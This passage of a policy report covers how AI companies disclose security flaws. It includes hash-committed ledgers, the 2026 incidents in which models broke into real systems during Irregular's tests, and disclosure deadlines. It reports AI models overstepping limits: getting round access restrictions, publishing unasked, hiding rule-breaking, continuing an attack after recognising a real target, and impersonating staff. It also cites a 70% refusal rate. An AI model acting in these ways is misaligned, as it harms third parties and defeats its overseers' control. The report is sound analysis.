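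An outsider can test a hosted AI platform only on servers that real customers are using. Anthropic would therefore need permission before using Claude to test ChatGPT's account system. A bug bounty programme can give this permission, but only for the systems it lists. OpenAI's programme did not include the help forum that Hacktron used, so a company that kept to the programme's scope might never have found that route.

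Anthropic doesn't need a rival's permission to examine open-source software that the rival uses. It can download the code, run Claude on its own copy and report any flaws to the maintainers. If the maintainers miss the deadline, Anthropic will publish a flaw that affects the rival's platform, even though it never sent a request to the rival's servers. The rival may not know about the flaw until then, because the report goes to the maintainers rather than to everyone who uses the software.

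OpenAI's policy has no similar clause on authorisation. It covers flaws that the company finds by reviewing code or through its own use of other companies' software and systems. The policy does not give OpenAI a right to break into anyone's servers, since the law still applies, but it covers some of the flaws from the Hugging Face incident more clearly than others. It clearly applied to the zero-day in the package server, which was in software that OpenAI ran itself. Hugging Face, however, had not agreed to any test, and OpenAI was warning the victim of a break-in as well as reporting flaws when it contacted the company.

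This problem may also arise outside tests of hacking skill. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, reports that the AI research group Transluce found agents probing data providers' websites for flaws during routine tasks. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's policy sets out a procedure for handling a flaw that an agent finds this way. The website's owner needs to know about the flaw, but the company that reports it may be admitting to unauthorised access.

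### Proving that a finding exists without revealing it

A company can announce that it has found a flaw without saying what the flaw is. Since July 2025 Project Zero has listed each new report within about a week, giving the vendor, the product, the date and the deadline. Willis (2025) explained that the team wanted suppliers' patches to reach users' devices sooner, because companies that build a supplier's code into their own products may be slow to pass on the fix.

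One entry concerns libheif, the image library that Hacktron's exploit targeted. Project Zero reported a flaw in it on 28 April 2026, and the developers fixed it on 18 May. A reader of the list in early May would have learned which library had a serious flaw, but not where in the code it was. Project Zero has argued that such information does not materially help attackers, because all complex software has flaws. That argument is weaker now that an attacker can have an agent search one library for days.

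Anthropic's public ledger reveals less at the start, because an entry does not name the software until the disclosure window closes. Each entry is a hash, a string of 128 letters and digits that Anthropic computes from a file detailing the finding, using a public formula called SHA-3-512. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string.

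Suppose the file for the Lantern flaw contains the words "Lantern's export page does not check permissions", and its fingerprint begins with 4be1. Anthropic publishes the fingerprint on 1 March, so readers know that it has found something but not in which program. It publishes the file on 31 March. A sceptic applies the formula to the file and gets the same string, which shows that Anthropic wrote exactly those words before it published the fingerprint. If Anthropic had changed the file after 1 March to make the finding look more impressive, the strings would not match.

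A real file has to be longer than this, because an attacker could guess thousands of short descriptions, apply the formula to each and see whether any produced the published string. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the actual files include an identifier, the location of the flaw, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it and a separate fingerprint of the proof of concept. Nobody could guess all of that without already knowing about the flaw.

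Anthropic reveals more as a finding moves towards publication. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, the ledger shows only the fingerprint and a date. After Anthropic sends the report, the ledger also shows the severity ratings and the date of discovery. The name of the project and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure window closes.

The date beside each fingerprint in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the fingerprint was first listed. Outsiders can therefore be sure only that the fingerprinted file existed by the time someone first saw or archived the fingerprint. That may still be enough to settle a dispute with a rival that later claims to have found the same flaw first. A fingerprint does not show that a finding is correct, since false alarms have fingerprints too. Anthropic never removes a fingerprint, so it can't silently drop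 a finding, but if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders may never learn what the finding was.

### Publication that nobody asked for

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview posted its exploit publicly without being asked. Anthropic says the model was trying to demonstrate its success, and does not describe any attempt by the model to get the weakness fixed. This makes the case a poor precedent for an AI that publishes a flaw to protect users or embarrass a rival. In another case, an early version posted internal material on a public page against the user's intent, and in rare cases early versions hid what they had done after breaking a rule. Because they publicised some actions and concealed others, the early versions do not seem to have had a settled approach to disclosure. Anthropic's explanation, that the model was trying to complete tasks by unwanted means, fits this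 evidence better. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, also links the behaviour to objectives users had assigned. Anthropic has not seen misbehaviour this severe in the final version.

An OpenAI model that had developed a better method for a public benchmark on training language models was told to report its results only in Slack, the company's messaging system. IT Brief UK reports that the model instead followed the benchmark's public instructions, got round the restrictions on outside access and submitted its work to a public code repository. OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other failures, then restored limited access with closer monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

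The model had published a research result, but the same mistake could easily expose a zero-day. Many open-source projects ask people to report bugs on a public page, and an agent that reported a security flaw there would make it public. OpenAI's policy is to avoid public trackers by default, but that helps only if the agent follows the policy when a project's own instructions conflict with it. In the near future, an AI seems more likely to publish a flaw unasked through this kind of accident than by deciding that the public has a right to know.

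### When a vendor ignores an agent's report

Suppose an agent reports a serious flaw in an AI platform and hears nothing. A human researcher would have good reasons to publish. Before Project Zero began, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Project Zero set deadlines, and by July 2025 it counted 95.5% of its reported flaws as fixed in time. Vendors may also have improved for other reasons, but one became 40% faster at responding over seven years of reports on the same product. A deadline has this effect only if vendors believe the researcher will publish.

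An agent might keep to deadlines better than people do. Anthropic's overdue reports show that even a company with a clear policy can miss its deadlines. Anthropic also identifies human triage and review as the slowest step in its programme, so requiring human approval can leave users unaware of a flaw for longer. If other models are likely to find the same flaw, the delay gives users less protection than it once did.

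Keeping to a deadline doesn't require an AI to decide anything. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero designed its new rule so that both the team and vendors could automate it, and an ordinary calendar program could publish a report on day 90. The difficult decisions come earlier, when someone has to judge whether the flaw is real, whether the right people received the report and what their silence means.

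An agent can be wrong about whether a flaw is real, why a maintainer hasn't answered, or whether a vendor has refused to fix it. Of the Claude findings that outside firms reviewed, about 6% were not real flaws. A maintainer who doesn't answer may be a volunteer on holiday, or the report may be in a spam folder. An agent that sends hundreds of reports may even cause the silence by overwhelming the people who would have answered. Someone who wants a flaw made public could also use prompt injection, planting a false message that the vendor has refused to fix it.

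The decision is harder still when the platform is hosted. Silvanovich notes that it has always been difficult to tell whether a vendor has fixed a flaw, particularly in code the vendor does not ship to users. A company could repair its login system overnight without replying to the report. The agent would have to try the attack again to find out, perhaps without permission.

Publication can't be undone, whereas a mistaken message to a third party usually can be corrected. Under its policy, Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence, and OpenAI's policy allows it to tell government bodies such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. An agent could safely do more of this work, such as sending reminders, looking for another contact, alerting a coordinator and publishing a fingerprint of the finding so that nobody could later deny that it existed.

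The case for automating publication is good once a person has confirmed the flaw, checked that the report arrived and set a publication date. Software can then publish on that date unless someone intervenes. The case for letting the agent make those decisions itself is much weaker, especially for a rival's hosted platform, where the agent may not have had permission to look for flaws and cannot see whether this one is still there.

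## Why AI companies would or would not expose each other's flaws

A company whose AI finds a flaw in a rival's platform usually has more to gain from reporting it privately than from publicising it. Publicity might win customers, but the rival can retaliate, and the finder's own platform may have the same flaw. Companies have a stronger reason to warn each other when they depend on the same supplier, but even then they may not coordinate what they tell the public. In 2026, models from four AI companies broke into outside systems during tests built by one supplier, and the companies announced this separately over seven weeks.

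### What a company could gain

An AI company that exposes a serious flaw in a rival's platform might win over some of the rival's customers. But switching platforms takes work, and a rival that repairs its hosted service overnight can tell customers that they are already safe.

To win customers by exposing a rival's flaw, a company would also need those who leave the rival to choose it, rather than another competitor or less AI altogether. Publicity about AI break-ins may hurt the whole industry. After Meta became the third company to report a break-in during Irregular's tests, Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio called the run of incidents "simply ridiculous" (Maundrill, 2026, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*).

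The argument also depends on the company not having the same flaw itself. Jailbreaks often transfer between models, so a company that published one for a rival's model might also expose its own model to attack. The same problem arises with flaws in open-source software that both companies use.

Credit for finding a flaw is a more dependable reward, and a company can earn it even if it reports the flaw privately. Security advisories often name the finder, and a company that sells AI for security work can cite the flaw as evidence of its model's skill.

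An AI company's best reason to report a flaw is to make a shared supplier safer. For example, OpenAI is working with the maker of its package server to patch the zero-day that OpenAI's agents used. OpenAI needs that patch, and it loses nothing when competitors that run the same software also benefit.

Companies also want to learn from each other's failures, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with competitors that hold such information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at its competitor Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript of the Hugging Face break-in.

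### What it could cost

An AI company that publicises zero-days in a rival's platform gives the rival a reason to retaliate, and the rival can probably find zero-days in the company's own platform. The rival can also withdraw its cooperation. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, although Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. The case shows how easily one AI company can shut another out, though the dispute was not about a flaw.

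A company that announces a flaw in a rival's hosted platform could be admitting to unauthorised access, and the rival might sue for false advertising if the announcement exaggerates the flaw.

Observers already doubt the motives of companies that disclose their own incidents. Javvad Malik of the security firm KnowBe4 told Maundrill that AI companies seemed to be engaged in "one-upmanship" over how powerful their models are. A company that publicised a rival's flaw would have an even more obvious motive. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) commends OpenAI for its openness about the Hugging Face incident, but also lists ways Anthropic's own incidents were less worrying than OpenAI's.

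Exposing a flaw can do a rival much more damage than the loss of a few customers. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak that led to Claude Fable 5's suspension. Amazon had little to gain from this because it is a large investor in Anthropic. A less friendly company could conclude that one jailbreak might take a competitor's best model off the market, and that a competitor could do the same to its own model.

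### Google and Microsoft in 2015

Rival technology companies have fought before over when to disclose flaws. In October 2014, Google's Project Zero reported a flaw in Windows to Microsoft that let someone with an ordinary account gain greater privileges. Microsoft scheduled a patch for 13 January 2015 and asked Google to wait for it. Google published the details on 11 January, when its 90-day deadline expired. Chris Betz of Microsoft complained publicly that the decision felt less like principle than a "gotcha", and that customers might suffer as a result.

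Google could reply that it gave every vendor, including Microsoft, the same 90 days. That is a good answer to the accusation of bias, but it doesn't show that publishing two days before a scheduled patch helped anyone. In February 2015 Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a patch on the way, which would have prevented the clash. Project Zero's 2026 rule again allows almost no extra time.

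In October 2017 Microsoft described a flaw it had found in Chrome and criticised Google in turn for putting the fix in public source code before users received it. Microsoft may not have meant this as revenge, but a company that publicises others' flaws should expect close scrutiny of its own patches.

Rivalry between AI companies differs from the Windows case in ways that mostly discourage disclosure. Google could test Windows on its own computers, but an outsider cannot do this with a hosted AI platform. The Windows flaw could not be used against Google's products, whereas a jailbreak for one model may work on another. AI companies also depend more on each other. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it and sells it computing power, so any damage to Anthropic's reputation would also hurt Google.

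### The break-ins during Irregular's tests

Irregular, the security laboratory that also evaluated GPT-6 Astra, builds exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company. In one of them, the model helps a malicious employee get into a production database. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers chose a company name they thought nobody used, but it matched a little-known real website. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models were told they had no internet access when they did. In a small fraction of runs, models attacked the real website instead of the simulated company.

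Anthropic discovered the problem. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It recognised each time that the company was real, but did not stop.
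- In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. It then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems.
- In the last, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

OpenAI (2026) says that one of its models exploited the real website with the matching name, then found and used credentials for the site. Meta's model exploited a flaw in an outside service. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, by guessing passwords in one case and using credentials from a public repository in the other two. Anthropic and OpenAI describe basic techniques, and OpenAI says its case involved no zero-day. The incidents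 are therefore better evidence of how companies disclose problems than of how well AI finds unknown flaws.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places the incidents in May, but Anthropic dates its earliest incident to April. Nobody acted on them until late July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies its three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
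| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |
| 4 August | OpenAI tells the public |
| By 6 August | Meta confirms its incident |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents |

Irregular privately warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and says it had notified all the relevant companies by the end of July. The public took much longer to learn which companies' models had broken into real systems.

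Irregular's statements gave the public an incomplete picture. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients. Irregular published its account a week later, according to the date given in Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026). It wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but later in the account mentioned only "some of the relevant parties". Google did not comment for another five weeks. A reader in August could reasonably have concluded that only three companies were involved.

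Irregular also attributes the disclosures to one issue in a single exercise. This fits the attacks on the website with the matching name, but not Anthropic's other two incidents, which happened in different exercises. Anthropic's incidents all had unintended internet access in common. Effort reports that on 9 September Anthropic raised its total to four incidents in seven runs.

### How the companies explained the separate announcements

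Google said nothing publicly about Gemini breaking into three real companies' sites during a test until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge. Google explained that it did not consider the incident misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It called the break-ins "mistaken identity" and said Gemini had stopped each time. Google's security team had also contacted the affected companies.

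That account of Gemini's behaviour is reasonable, but it is a poor reason to stay silent about the break-ins. They mattered to other evaluators and to the owners of small websites, regardless of what Gemini believed about its targets. Anthropic also thought its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it published them six days after identifying them.

Meta said it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Irregular said it had timed its account to respect its customers' own disclosure processes. A testing company depends on AI companies' trust, so it would be reluctant to name a client before the client was ready. But this reluctance gives each client a veto over what the public learns about a problem the clients share.

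### What a joint notice would have changed

A joint notice at the end of July would have come too late to prevent the break-ins. It also would not have sped up the repair, which Irregular says it completed before Anthropic's announcement.

It would have changed how people understood the incidents. Constantin points out that four companies losing control of four models suggests a problem with what AI can do, whereas one badly configured test environment suggests a problem with managing a supplier. Both explanations are partly true, since a safer environment would have contained the models, but Opus 4.7 still continued after recognising a real company. With the four accounts side by side, readers could have compared how each model behaved once it had signs that its target was real.

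Irregular says that models from several of its customers were involved in the attacks on the website. A single notice would also have helped the website's owner, because it could have listed which models got in, what they took and which credentials to replace. With separate notices, the owner had to piece this together and might have thought the first one covered the whole incident.

A warning might have helped other evaluators most, but only if it had come immediately. On 25 July, the day after Anthropic identified its incidents, the UK AI Security Institute started a test with internet access deliberately switched on. It detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and eventually identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI says the institute had not told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. A warning on 24 July might have led the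 institute to add that instruction, though it would have had less than a day to do so.

Public warnings don't always work either. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October, after all four companies had issued public warnings. Agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff during tests involving another evaluator, Trajectory Labs.

A full joint report would also have made the quickest company wait for the slowest. Irregular could have avoided this delay by publishing a short notice on 30 July that gave the cause and the number of companies affected, and letting each company add details later.

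### Channels between companies

AI companies already have ways to warn each other without publicity. In 2023, Anthropic proposed that developers privately disclose significant risks to one another, along with measures to reduce them. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* says that the company was piloting the process with other labs, but names no participants and reports no results.

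The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provides a more formal channel. In March 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities in advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all belong to it, so they could have used it to issue a joint warning in July 2026. OpenAI and Meta both say they learned of their incidents from Irregular. The forum may also have passed on warnings, but neither company mentions any.

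Some newer arrangements include more organisations. Anthropic originally expected partners in Project Glasswing to keep their findings inside the programme. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, it later let them share findings with other companies, regulators, maintainers and the public, subject to the usual norms of responsible disclosure. The change allows partners that compete with Anthropic, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, to warn outsiders, but does not require them to. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that a group led by NVIDIA had also announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange.

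In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models by agreement. Each ran its own safety evaluations with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, which reduced its errors but made it less useful.

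This arrangement removed several of the usual deterrents to exposing a rival. Each company had permission and published criticism of the other, and neither could easily accuse the other of acting without warning. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by then, so criticism of its older models did less commercial harm. But the exercise examined how models behave, not whether an outsider could break into accounts or servers. A company might be much more reluctant to invite a competitor to look for flaws in those.

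None of these channels gives an independent researcher an easy way to report a flaw that affects several companies. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. Researchers would fill in a standard report describing the system, the flaw and how to reproduce it. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose model might have the flaw. AI companies would accept a wide range of reports and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules.

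A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on eight services might today have to find eight addresses, agree to eight sets of terms and decide what to do if three companies never answer. Under the proposal, she would file one report and the centre would handle the rest. CERT/CC did something similar when it published a note on jailbreaks affecting several AI services, so the idea is practical on a small scale.

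A coordination centre could also help rivals, because a report from a neutral body looks less like an attack. But it would have to protect a valuable collection of unpatched flaws, and someone would have to pay for triage. Longpre and colleagues designed the legal protection for good-faith researchers. AI companies might refuse to extend it to a competitor, whose employees could learn a lot about a platform while searching it for flaws.

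### Legal duties to report

As of December 2026, the three main laws on reporting AI or software incidents do not generally require a company to report a flaw it finds in a rival's product.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models |
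| What they must report | A flaw in their own product that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting its security | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents involving their own models |
| To whom | A designated national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
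| How fast | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. For an exploited flaw, the product's maker must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The act covers servers that a product needs to function, but generally not services that people use only through a website. It defines exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", and it is unclear whether that term includes an AI agent that breaks in while looking for test answers.

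The act's rule on components comes closest to a duty to report someone else's flaw. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its own product must tell whoever makes or maintains that component. An AI company that finds a flaw in an open-source library inside its desktop program would have to tell the library's maintainers, but not a competitor that uses the same library.

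Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves harm such as death, major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, so an unexploited flaw does not count. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets more precise reporting deadlines for signatories, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach related to their model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has not.

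SB 53 sets a high threshold for critical safety incidents. They mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, although a model deceiving its developer to escape controls can also qualify if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover such events.

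Suppose Claude finds a way for one ChatGPT customer to read another's conversations, and there is no sign that anyone has exploited it. These laws would not require Anthropic to tell OpenAI, a regulator or the public. They would require OpenAI to report the flaw only if someone exploited it or it led to an incident serious enough to qualify.

Anthropic could still voluntarily report a flaw in a rival's product. The Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone notify a national response team or ENISA of a product flaw, which gives a company an alternative to confronting its rival or going public. SB 53 also gives members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents.

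Some governments and commentators want stronger reporting duties. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents so that companies and countries could learn from each other's failures (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the recent testing failures came from faulty environments and that Congress could set up a reporting system to help prevent further failures. Both proposals concern incidents, so they might not cover a flaw that one company finds in another's platform before anyone has exploited it.

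## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Publishing a flaw once a patch exists usually helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing it earlier usually helps attackers more, unless they already know about the flaw or the publicity brings the patch much sooner. AI strengthens the case for publishing because it makes someone else more likely to find a flaw that is kept secret, but it also strengthens the case against because it helps attackers exploit a published flaw faster.

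### The two arguments

The case for early publication has three premises:

- Other people will find the flaw anyway, so secrecy protects users only for a while.
- Publicity, or a credible threat of it, makes the vendor fix the flaw sooner.
- Users can protect themselves once they know.

Critics reply that published details save attackers the work of finding the flaw, and sometimes of figuring out how to exploit it. They add that many users install patches late, so publication can hurt those users even when a patch is ready.

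How far these claims hold depends on the flaw and the user. A bank's security team may act on an advisory within an hour, but if a university laboratory has forgotten that it runs Lantern, nobody there will read the advisory.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two attempts to measure rediscovery in 2017 produced very different results. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private exploit-development group's records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They checked how many of the underlying flaws other people had found and made public.

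*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined reports of 2,679 flaws, mostly of high or critical severity, in Chrome, Android, Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws had a second, independent report, with rates ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android.

| Share of flaws that someone else found | Within 1 month | Within 3 months | Within 1 year |
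|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private stockpile (median) | 0% | 0.87% | 5.76% |
| Chrome | 6.9% | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android | 13.9% | 20.2% | 21.9% |

Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of flaws. The private group kept flaws useful in real operations, and may have looked in different places and with different methods from people who report bugs. Herr and colleagues studied flaws in popular products with bug bounties, where many people were looking at once. A flaw that an AI agent finds in well-known open-source code, using a tool anyone can buy, seems closer to the flaws in the Herr study.

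Both studies probably undercount, because neither could include attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet. Vendors' records are also incomplete. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before two teams found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one of them.

Most of the evidence since AI agents arrived comes from maintainers, who describe far more rediscovery than before. Greg KH (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that different groups were reporting the same Linux kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, and that duplicates, which had never happened before, now came in daily. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the kernel's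 new documentation says that bugs found with AI surface among several researchers "often on the same day".

None of these accounts gives the share of flaws that a second person also found. The Linux kernel is some of the most closely searched code, so two people might very rarely find the same flaw in a small project.

The kernel's maintainers nevertheless changed their rules, and by May 2026 their documentation required people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. One participant in the discussion that Greg KH joined had argued that such flaws "should be considered already publicly known". That goes too far as a general rule. If three honest researchers can find a flaw in a day, an attacker could too, but most attackers may not have looked for it.

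*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the US standards institute NIST, describes a case from October 2026. Three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, within six weeks of each other, and attackers began trying to exploit it before the agreed publication date. The attackers may have found the flaw themselves, or news of it may have leaked as more people learned of it.

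### What a shorter deadline gains

A simple model shows how much the rate of rediscovery matters. Suppose other people find a flaw at a constant average rate of r per year. On any one day the flaw stays undiscovered with a probability of about 1 − r/365. Over t days these daily chances multiply to about e^(−rt/365), where e is roughly 2.718. The chance that at least one other person finds the flaw within t days is therefore

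1 − e^(−rt/365).

RAND's data suggest that r, the yearly rate at which others rediscover a flaw, is low. Ablon and Bogart estimated that a flaw in the stockpile they studied survives 6.9 years on average before someone else publishes it, which implies an r of about 0.145. The yearly rediscovery figure of 5.76% implies about 0.06. At r = 0.1, the chance of rediscovery is 2.4% within 90 days and 0.8% within 30.

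Suppose many AI agents search the same code, and together they rediscover a given flaw at a rate (r) of 3 per year. Independent rates add up, so thirty teams with a rate of 0.1 each would produce this. The chance that at least one of them finds the flaw is then 52% within 90 days and 22% within 30. Nobody has measured such a rate for AI, but 3 isn't absurd. In the first month after a report, Android flaws were rediscovered at a rate equivalent to about 1.8 per year, years before AI agents could do this work.

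For every 1,000 serious flaws, Anthropic's cut in its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 would prevent about 16 rediscoveries before the deadline if the annual rediscovery rate r is 0.1, and about 304 if it is 3.

But those gains depend on the patch also arriving on day 30. If Anthropic publishes then and the maintainers need until day 90, every attacker has 60 days to use a flaw that users cannot patch. One way to compare the options is to count the days on which someone besides the finder and the maintainers is likely to know about an unpatched flaw. With secrecy until a patch on day T, the expected number is

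T − (365/r)(1 − e^(−rT/365)).

After early publication, every day until the patch counts in full.

| | Expected days at r = 0.1 | Expected days at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication and patch on day 90 | 1.1 | 26.4 |
| Publication on day 30, patch on day 90 | 60.1 | 63.4 |
| Publication and patch on day 30 | 0.1 | 3.4 |

Even at r = 3, publishing on day 30 without a patch more than doubles exposure. Publication would reduce exposure only if it brought the patch forward from day 90 to before day 53. At r = 0.1, the patch would have to arrive within about a day of publication.

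This comparison favours early publication in two ways. It assumes that one outside finder is as dangerous as the whole public, and that a harmless researcher is as dangerous as a criminal. But it leaves out anything users can do to protect themselves before a patch, which is one of the main reasons to publish. It also ends when the patch is released, although many users will not have installed it by then.

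The constant rate is also a simplification. If Chrome's first-month rate had continued, other people would have found 58% of its flaws within a year, but the actual figure was about 10%. This is probably because several people find the easy flaws quickly, while the hard ones last much longer. Reports also mostly stop after a patch, since people have little reason to tell a vendor about a flaw it has fixed. If AI-found flaws follow the same pattern, much of the risk comes before even a 30-day deadline, and only a very fast patch would avoid it.

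### Whether publicity brings the patch sooner

Project Zero's experience with deadlines is good evidence that vendors respond to a threat of publication. More recent data are consistent with this but do not prove it. The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors with a 120-day deadline. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 of its advisories and found that, for fixed flaws, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

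Vendors seem to use most of the time they get. A shorter deadline might therefore make them faster, but the programme may just have chosen a deadline close to how long the work takes. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that quarter included only 28 fixed cases.

Chrome is an example of how fast a well-staffed vendor can fix flaws. Its median time to fix flaws reported by outsiders fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026. For reports that credit an AI system with finding the flaw, the median was between 16 and 26 days. These reports may include better evidence or concern easier flaws, so the difference does not show that AI made Chrome's engineers faster.

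All this concerns the threat of publication, which is different from publishing first and hoping that a patch follows. A vendor that has been ignoring a report can respond to pressure, but a volunteer who already spends every evening on other reports has no time to spare, and publication would only attract attackers to the project.

People have also long doubted whether fixing one flaw does much good. If software contains plenty of similar flaws, an attacker who loses one can find another, and Ablon and Bogart note that some people use this to justify keeping flaws secret. Lbath and colleagues found no sign in 2026 that flaws were running out in the code they could date. Still, an attacker has to work to find a new flaw but can get a published, unpatched one with very little effort.

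### Whether users act on a warning

Users can sometimes protect themselves before there is a patch. If someone announced that a stranger could delete models through Lantern's remote management feature, the hospital could switch the feature off or block access to it from outside its network. But the announcement would have to be specific enough to act on, so attackers could also learn from it where to look.

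When a patch exists, most organisations are slow to install it. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of large organisations in which patches for ordinary desktop programs could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. They also cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. Attackers were already using these flaws, so a lack of warning is unlikely to explain most of the delay.

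How updates are delivered may matter more than how prominently they are announced. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, silent updates reached half of them in 27 days, while manual updates took 41. Anthropic released full technical details roughly 30 days after the patch. If Lantern's users updated at the same rates, more than half would still have been exposed by then with manual updates, and almost half with silent ones.

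An advisory lets users protect themselves mainly if they are organisations with the staff to act on it. It helps everyone else chiefly by prompting someone upstream, such as a software distributor or cloud provider, to send out the fix.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Before AI agents, published details could save a skilled attacker a few weeks. The exploit developers in RAND's study took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and finished 71% of their exploits within 31 days. Finding the flaw generally took longer.

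AI has cut much of the work of turning public information into exploits. Lbath and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines within hours, starting from public patches. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out. These results support Silvanovich's view that holding back details after a patch gains little. They also strengthen the case against publishing anything before the patch, since an agent could start work from even a brief description.

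The data on real attacks are harder to interpret. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, tracks the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation. It was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates the 2025 average at −7 days, meaning exploitation came a week before the patch.

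The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. Suppose they exploit three flaws five days after the patch and a fourth 43 days before it. The average is −7 days, but patching promptly would have protected users against three of the four.

The timing is steadier in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws listed there within 90 days of their CVE record. In every year from 2022 to 2026, the median gap between record and listing was two to five days, and 24% to 30% of the flaws were listed by the day of the record. CISA may list a flaw well after the first attack, so the true share that attackers used before publication is probably higher. Neither figure showed a trend over those years, which would be surprising if AI had already made attackers much faster.

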